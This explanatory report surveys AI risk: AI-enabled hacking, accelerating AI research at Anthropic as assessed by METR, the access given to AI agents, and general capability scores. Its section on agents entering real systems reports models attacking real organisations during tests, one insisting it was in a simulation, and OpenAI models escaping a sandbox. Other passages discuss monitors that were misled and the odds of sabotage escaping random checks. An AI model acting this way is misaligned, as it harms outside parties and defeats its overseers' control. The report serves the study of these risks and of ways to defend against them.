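The value of the delay depends on how fast people install patches. Suppose a patch is available on the first day and half of the remaining unpatched machines receive it every two months. If weaker attackers obtain the ability after one month, 71% of the machines are still exposed, compared with 12.5% after six months and less than 2% after a year. But if one machine in ten is never patched, 21% are exposed after six months and the share never falls below 10%. A longer delay does little to protect those machines, which may include old hospital equipment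 or factory controls that owners are afraid to update.

A head start also doesn't protect against a state that builds or steals a comparable model. It mainly protects against criminals and small groups, who are more numerous and often harder to deter. The rise in attacks that use cheap open models suggests that these groups can already exploit old, neglected weaknesses. The head start still matters for the research skills that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy, if cheap models don't yet have them.

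### From many intrusions to a catastrophe

Computer attacks have already caused large-scale damage. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in losses. That is ten times the damage threshold in California's law, but the companies recovered, so it did no lasting damage to world systems. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but staff restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand.

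An attack would do far more harm if it stopped services that keep people alive and no one could restore them quickly. A company can often recover deleted files from a backup, but replacing large electrical transformers destroyed in an attack could take a year or more. Water pumps, hospitals and food distribution all depend on electricity. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, warns that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Cooling Tower is some evidence that models can move through an industrial network, but causing physical damage may also require getting past mechanical safety devices and staff who can switch to manual control.

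Many failures at once are much worse than the same number spread over a year, because neighbouring regions can't lend spare capacity or repair crews. Suppose a grid has 20 power stations and can cope with losing any four. If each has an independent 5% chance of being out of action on a given day, the chance of losing five or more is about 0.3%. If instead all 20 use the same software, and a flaw in it has a 5% chance of disabling them together on a given day, the chance is about 20 times as high. Connections between systems have a similar effect. In the 2026 Locked Shields defence exercise, the organisers linked the teams' simulated power plants to a shared transmission system. SANS Institute, which helped to build the simulation, reports that an attack on that system affected every team.

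AI could make simultaneous attacks easier by replacing the large staff needed to prepare them. If a skilled team can prepare one intrusion a month, it would need more than eight years to prepare intrusions into 100 electricity companies, and defenders would probably discover the earliest ones long before the last was ready. A hundred AI agents might prepare them all in days.

Most attackers have little reason to cause a catastrophe, since criminals want victims who can pay, and a state that destroyed another's power grid would risk war. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed and scale without fundamentally changing their goals. Greater scale could still lead to a disaster nobody intended, because self-spreading software can go far beyond its first target. AI agents have also entered real systems during tests without their operators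 intending it, so not every attack needs a human attacker.

Hacking could also contribute to a catastrophe without disrupting any service. A thief who copied the weights of a leading model could remove its safeguards and run it on other computers, gaining its expertise in biology and persuasion as well as its skill at hacking. Defenders could patch the flaw that let the thief in, but the thief would still have the copied weights.

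## Acceleration of AI research itself

Attackers and defenders both depend on how good the available AI models are, and AI companies now use their models to build better ones. Faster AI research can cause harm only indirectly, by speeding up improvements in hacking skill, biological expertise and every other dangerous ability, and by leaving defenders less time to prepare.

Suppose that at today's rate models will reach a dangerous level of ability in four years, and that a defence against it will take three years to build. If AI progress doubles in speed but work on the defence doesn't, models will reach that level a year before the defence is ready. Faster progress can also shorten the head start that developers give defenders. If every developer doubled its speed, attackers who would have obtained a similar model after six months would obtain one after three. If owners patch half of the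 remaining vulnerable machines every two months, 35% would still be exposed when attackers obtained the model, instead of 12.5%.

AI already does much of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The same figures show that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

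### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Of these fields, the company currently assesses only AI research, partly because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

A model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also reach the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still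 faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, together equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. Two such years give a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase. A company that doubled each of the two gains in one year, from threefold to sixfold, would get only a 36-fold increase.

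If computing power only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate (3 × 3 × 3), so research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast.

### Why doubling researchers' productivity is not enough

Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If each quantity is a multiple of its former level, then

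speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

The table applies this to Anthropic's example, with no extra computing power for experiments.

| Researchers' productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Total gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 9-fold |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 14-fold |
| 4 times | 2 times | 27-fold |
| 9 times | 3 times | 81-fold |

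Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would initially require researchers to be four to nine times as productive. After several months of faster progress, the easiest discoveries would already have been made, so researchers might then need to be about ten times as productive.

Productivity is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Writing code is also only part of their work, and doing it faster doesn't speed up the rest.

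In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of such claims, which is whether the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold. This is close to Cotra's own estimate of tenfold, but METR has found that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

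### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR spent more than eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

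Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evidence that METR could publish. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

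Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate, could explain the results from public models alone. Including unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove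 confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The company wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Models have not met the condition about replacing researchers, since METR found that they could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. It is unclear whether progress has doubled, because the index's best estimate is just under 2 and the confidence interval extends well to either side.

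The same question had come up in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR agreed with the February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

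In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

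### When progress would speed up by itself

A single large increase in research labour might double the rate of progress only for a time, because many discoveries would come sooner but later ones would take more work. An intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less, would require a feedback loop strong enough to overcome this growing difficulty.

Chan and colleagues describe the loop for a future in which AI does all AI research and the supply of chips stays fixed. If software quality (roughly, how much AI can do with given hardware) doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. The result depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles. Progress gradually slows if r is less than 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and speeds up by itself if r is greater than 1.

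Their equation is

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

where A is software quality, c is a constant, λ is how strongly extra research input speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly discoveries become harder. The ratio λ/β is r, so the growth rate rises with A whenever r is greater than 1.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow. The table is based on Chan and colleagues' assumption that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, with β held at its estimated value of about 1.

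| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Takes 23% longer | 9 years |
| 1 | Takes as long | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 (the average estimate) | Takes 24% less time | 1.4 years |

In the last case, progress after the nine doublings would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. But the same formula gives infinite software quality after about 19 months, which is impossible. So r must fall below 1 at some point, though nobody knows how much progress would happen before it does.

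The estimates of r may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from better hardware. They could instead be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) considered whether AI was already improving AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself, with people still doing part of the work. They calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive, and roughly estimated the actual gain at 9%. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points, which at 9% a point would make research about 1.5 times as productive, short of the roughly twofold increase needed. They concluded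 that progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point had been rising.

### Computing power and diminishing returns

AI could make research labour extremely plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level models cost no more to run than today's. Progress would then depend on whatever remained scarce, most likely computing power for experiments.

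If AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the computing power for experiments stays the same, algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast under Cotra's square-root formula. But if every useful experiment requires a fixed amount of computing power, progress does not speed up. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines which case is closer to reality, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing power in their main model, but could hardly do so when they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models.

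The answer therefore depends on how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from small experiments. They can already do this for some properties, and better methods might extend it to others. Computing power for experiments is already a major expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experimental work and about 10% for final training runs. Research agents also need chips, so running more agents can leave fewer chips for experiments.

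The largest training runs can last three months or more. If each generation of models needed such a run before work on the next could start, a company could complete at most four generations a year, however fast its researchers worked. It might partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by finding ways to train models faster.

Diminishing returns could also end a burst of progress after AI has found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think AI has so far found only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

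The doubling METR measured is good evidence that these limits have not yet prevented a substantial acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A tenfold speed-up is much less certain because experiments and training time would constrain it far more, and no company has yet shown that it can work around those limits.

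### How faster progress could lead to harm

METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, though it thought the models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a model's current danger depends on what it can do, what it can access and how it behaves, not on how quickly its developer built it. Faster research could also bring medical cures and better safety methods sooner.

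Progress in AI research may not carry over to the most dangerous abilities. Models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers, but biology depends more on slow and costly experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from broader abilities that affect the rest of the world. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that models are improving twice as fast at persuasion or weapons design.

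Where dangerous abilities improve faster, the effect depends on whether defences can keep up. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person.

Faster progress could also make a company's or country's lead more valuable. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead is equivalent to a year at the old pace, and if it becomes ten times faster, the same lead is equivalent to five years. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, or that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. They also acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep even superhuman AI from speeding up other technologies much.

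As AI does more of the research inside AI companies, people there may lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. A misaligned system could then tamper with its successors more easily. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, but this works only if that AI is trustworthy.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A company could also help safety measures catch up by devoting more of its faster research to them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but the company dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

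## The access and authority an AI system is given

A model that nobody has connected to other systems can only write text, however capable it is. Some researchers therefore think an AI system's power to do harm depends less on its ability than on what people let it access.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People owe most of their power to tools rather than to better brains, and AI is one of those tools. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI system and people who also use AI, and the gap between the two may stay small.

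*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's restatement of their thesis, describes a long chain of causes between a better model and any effect on society. Companies have to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Since many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

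They conclude that people can control AI without first solving alignment. One method is the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each program only the permissions its job needs. They do not want a person to approve every action, because this would either cancel the benefits of automation or lead the reviewer to approve actions without checking them.

Katja Grace reached a similar view by a different argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge, institutions and trade that other people built up. How much of these someone can use depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them. An AI system would be in the same position.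 People might decline to employ it on those terms, and if its owners keep what it earns, it doesn't accumulate savings.

Grace also doubts that being smarter than everyone else brings control. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century.

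These comparisons are better evidence about one clever AI system than about a million copies of it, because von Neumann could not work in a thousand laboratories at once. Grace accepts that the total quantity of AI thinking matters, and that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She concludes that catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern but far from certain.

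Part of the dispute is about how to define intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined it as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Heads of state achieve a great deal because of their office, so this definition counts access as part of ability, as does the definition of the "strategically superhuman" agent.

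### How ability becomes access

The main reply to these arguments is that a capable system can obtain access it doesn't start with. It might persuade someone to let it in, as some of the experiments on persuasion suggest, or it might break in. It might also be so useful that people choose to give it access. Grace mentions a version of the persuasion route, a constant risk that people willingly give power to AI systems that argue movingly for it.

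Being useful is probably the most important of the three, because it requires no misbehaviour. By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, and the company's managers had allowed this without being deceived. Access gained this way may also be hard to withdraw, because an organisation whose staff stop doing a job themselves soon lacks people who know how to do it.

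The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario AI 2027, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption matters but disagrees about how fast it will be. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to delay the use of advanced AI for a very long time, perhaps decades. The AI Futures Project disputes this and also denies that control without alignment is enough. Competition is one reason to expect faster adoption. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* notes that in AI 2027 the United States and China set up special economic zones to free AI from some of the usual obstacles.

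As of February 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI spread faster than the personal computer had. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this counts as rapid adoption. They have a point, because asking a chatbot for a recipe gives it no authority. The Anthropic figure is more worrying evidence, though it comes from a company unusually enthusiastic about its own product.

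A small calculation shows why the argument shifts as models improve. Let g be the chance that people give a system some dangerous form of access, on purpose or by mistake, and let o be the chance that it could otherwise obtain that access itself. Then

chance of access = 1 − (1 − g) × (1 − o)

If g is 10% and o is 1%, the system has about an 11% chance of access, and careful permissions that bring g to zero reduce this to 1%. If o is 50%, the same permissions reduce the chance only from 55% to 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works well in the first case and badly in the second, so its value mainly depends on how quickly o rises and whether defenders can use AI to hold it down.

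### Measuring access

Access is easier to count than persuasiveness or strategic skill, and companies already record much of it for their human employees.

| Quantity | How to count it | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Systems that an agent can read, change or shut down | Passwords stored there that open further systems |
| Spending limit | Money an agent can commit before a person approves it | The total across many agents |
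| Decisions without review | Share of actions that take effect before anyone checks them | Whether the checker would recognise a harmful action |
| Reversibility | Time and cost of undoing the worst action the agent could take | Harm that happens before anyone notices |
| Dependence on one model | Share of critical organisations that rely on the same model | Use by their suppliers |

Even a low spending limit per agent can allow large total spending when many agents are running. If 1,000 agents can each spend $500 a day, together they could commit $3.5 million in a week.

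The risk from leaving a share of decisions unreviewed depends on how many harmful actions an agent needs to take. Suppose people check a random 5% of an agent's actions and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. Each harmful action then has a 4% chance of discovery. An agent that takes 50 such actions has a 13% chance of escaping notice, while an agent that needs only one has a 96% chance. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence against repeated small thefts but a poor one against a single act of sabotage. It makes more sense to check every irreversible action beforehand and a random sample of the rest.

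Dependence on one model can be measured with an index that economists use for market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each model's share of critical organisations. With five models of equal share, the index is 0.2. If one model has 80% and four others have 5% each, it is 0.65. The index equals the share of critical organisations that would be affected, on average, if someone found a serious flaw in the model used by a randomly chosen one.

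### When agents entered real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A fourth, from January, came to light in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the security company Irregular. According to their instructions, the models had no internet connection, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

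Two other cases from that summer differ in the access the models were given. In August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In the other case, OpenAI's models had no such access but used an unknown flaw to escape from a sealed test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

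| Model | How it reached outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mistake in the setup | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Mistake in the setup | Entered outside accounts, then stopped on realising they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistake in the setup | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target |
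| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Mistake in the setup | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Mythos 5, in AISI's test | Deliberate permission | Took unauthorised actions on the internet |
| OpenAI's models | Their own hacking ability | Escaped from the test environment |

Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Ability also mattered, because breaking into the systems of real companies takes skill, and the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A weaker model with the same internet connection would probably have failed. In the OpenAI case, the AI also used its ability to gain access, which is what critics of Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

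The effect of propensity is clearest where access and ability were similar. Anthropic considers its internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Both worked in exercises that contained the same kind of mistake, and both saw plenty of evidence that the internet was real. The research model eventually accepted this and stopped, while Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic restarted the research model from various points in its run, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time was partly luck.

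Anthropic then simulated the situation and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If those rates held outside the simulation, the change in propensity would prevent about five of every eight harmful runs without making the models less capable. The rates may not hold, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

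Anthropic changed its account of the causes. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning tended to favour whatever let them continue. The evidence for this is fairly strong for Mythos 5. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

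None of the four models tried to hide what it was doing, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise, so these were not attempts to take power. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious, which shows that a developer may get little warning. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. The true rate was higher if the search missed any, but even at this rate a company that does hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several such cases. A larger search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe.

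Reading a model's reasoning is also an imperfect form of review. Anthropic tested new monitors on records of the incidents. Those that reviewed the model's written reasoning after the fact missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because its claim to be in a simulation misled them too. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

Many of the immediate repairs reduced access. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to more isolated environments and asked its testing partners to confirm before every exercise that the environment was sealed. A wider security effort, begun in April before the company discovered the incidents, also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. AISI also changed its evaluation security and said in October that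 work remained. A developer can close a network connection in minutes, whereas changing a model's propensities requires more training with uncertain results, so access is the natural thing to fix first, as long as the model can't reopen the connection.

### A threshold defined by use

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings takes access into account. A system needs only moderate autonomy and subterfuge to meet it if people rely on the system heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets. The system can meet the threshold without intending harm, as long as it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe if something directed it towards that end, deliberately or not.

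Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, and later perhaps to systems in government.

Most thresholds describe a model, so a developer can test for them before release. This one also depends on the job the model is given. The same weights could be below the threshold in a customer-service department and above it in a laboratory that trains new models. A company could also cross it without a new model, by giving an existing one permission to approve its own code. A test before release therefore can't show whether a model will cross the threshold, and someone has to keep checking how people use it afterwards.

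For systems past the threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is only just plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the models cannot do. An early example is the pilot report in which Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage. Later arguments would have to combine access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive. According to the policy, sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible, which is why review is so important.

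The policy has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic firmly plans only to publish risk reports describing its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It expects to meet the stricter recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will. Second, the policy puts no numbers on "highly relied on" or "extensive access", although these are among the easier things to count. A developer could publish the share of changes to its training code that take effect without human review. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how close a company is to the threshold or whether it has already crossed it.

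### Gradual disempowerment

People could also transfer authority to AI through a series of sensible decisions, without any sabotage or break-in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a mild version in which people stay rich, living on investments, government payments or a basic income, while human labour's share of national income falls towards zero. AI systems control more of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions, and markets come to serve AI activity rather than what people want. Output could grow rapidly throughout, so the usual economic statistics would look excellent.

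The quantity to watch on this route is the share of human work and decisions that AI has replaced. If AI took over 10% of the remaining human decisions each year, people would still make 35% of the decisions they make now after ten years and 12% after twenty, and no single year would look like a turning point. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would make this shift take longer and give institutions more chances to adapt, but it wouldn't change the direction.

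People can delegate a task without losing control of it. Voters delegate to governments and patients to surgeons, but they can still object or choose someone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes effective human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence over important goals and rules). Under its definition, people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. The scale is conceptual and does not provide a way to measure agency. It also does not specify how influence is distributed, which matters a great deal if a few owners of AI systems hold nearly all of it.

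A practical substitute might be the time people would need to take a job back from the AI. If a ministry has replaced 950 of its 1,000 caseworkers and can train 100 new ones a year, recovery would take nine and a half years. If it had kept half its caseworkers practised in the work, recovery would take five. Institutions could test this by occasionally switching the AI off for a day, as hospitals test their emergency generators.

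Grace, of AI Impacts, points out that the standard case for AI takeover applies almost word for word to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, are far more capable than any individual, and seek power, yet people mostly keep them in check. This may be because corporations are made of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. If so, the comparison is less reassuring about this route than it first seems, because replacing the staff with AI would remove that check, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

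This route therefore depends much less on extraordinary ability than the others. A system only has to be good and cheap enough that delegating to it seems sensible, and many systems that can't outwit anyone can meet that standard.

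## Whether one general score could replace the separate measures

Testing a model separately for hacking, biology, persuasion and other dangerous abilities takes a lot of expert work. If these abilities rise together, regulators could learn almost as much from one score for general ability, with much less work. The score could not measure access, which depends on how people use a model, but it might measure what the model can do.

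Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high between tests of different subjects as between tests of the same subject.

### Turning many scores into one

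Researchers usually start with a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale the columns to have the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Factor analysis is a similar method that tries to isolate what the tests have in common. In both cases, the share of variation that the first component or factor explains indicates how much a single number captures.

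If every pair among b benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains

share = (1 + (b − 1) × r) / b

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variation. That share would be about 8% if the benchmarks were unrelated and 81% if every pair had a correlation of 0.79.

This method needs a fairly complete table, but few models have taken every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used in a modified form to measure the acceleration of research at Anthropic, gets around the problem with a technique from school examinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

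expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from whatever scores exist. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

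### How much one number explains

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) analysed base and chat models separately. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's study used newer models.

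| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a lower share, about half, across a wider range of tasks that included using a computer and understanding video. It also found a weak second component, on which models scored highly if they were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude.

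Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But under the second explanation, a developer could make a model better or worse at hacking than other models with the same general score, by putting unusual effort into hacking or none at all. The Claude component is slight evidence for the second explanation, since it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

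Some of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so including models from a wide range of dates raises the correlations between tests. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the tests' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out no change. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) made a similar adjustment for scale, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

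Particular pairs of tests can correlate much more weakly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found only positive correlations among six benchmarks, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge was 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations came from as few as five models, so the low figure could be due to chance. Still, a regulator often has to compare models released in the same few months, and a general score is least informative for those comparisons.

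### Whether dangerous abilities follow the general score

Ren and colleagues compared their general score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for computer security. The mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 0.82. In 2024, a general score therefore predicted a model's hazardous knowledge about as well as a student's score on one of those sections predicts their score on the other.

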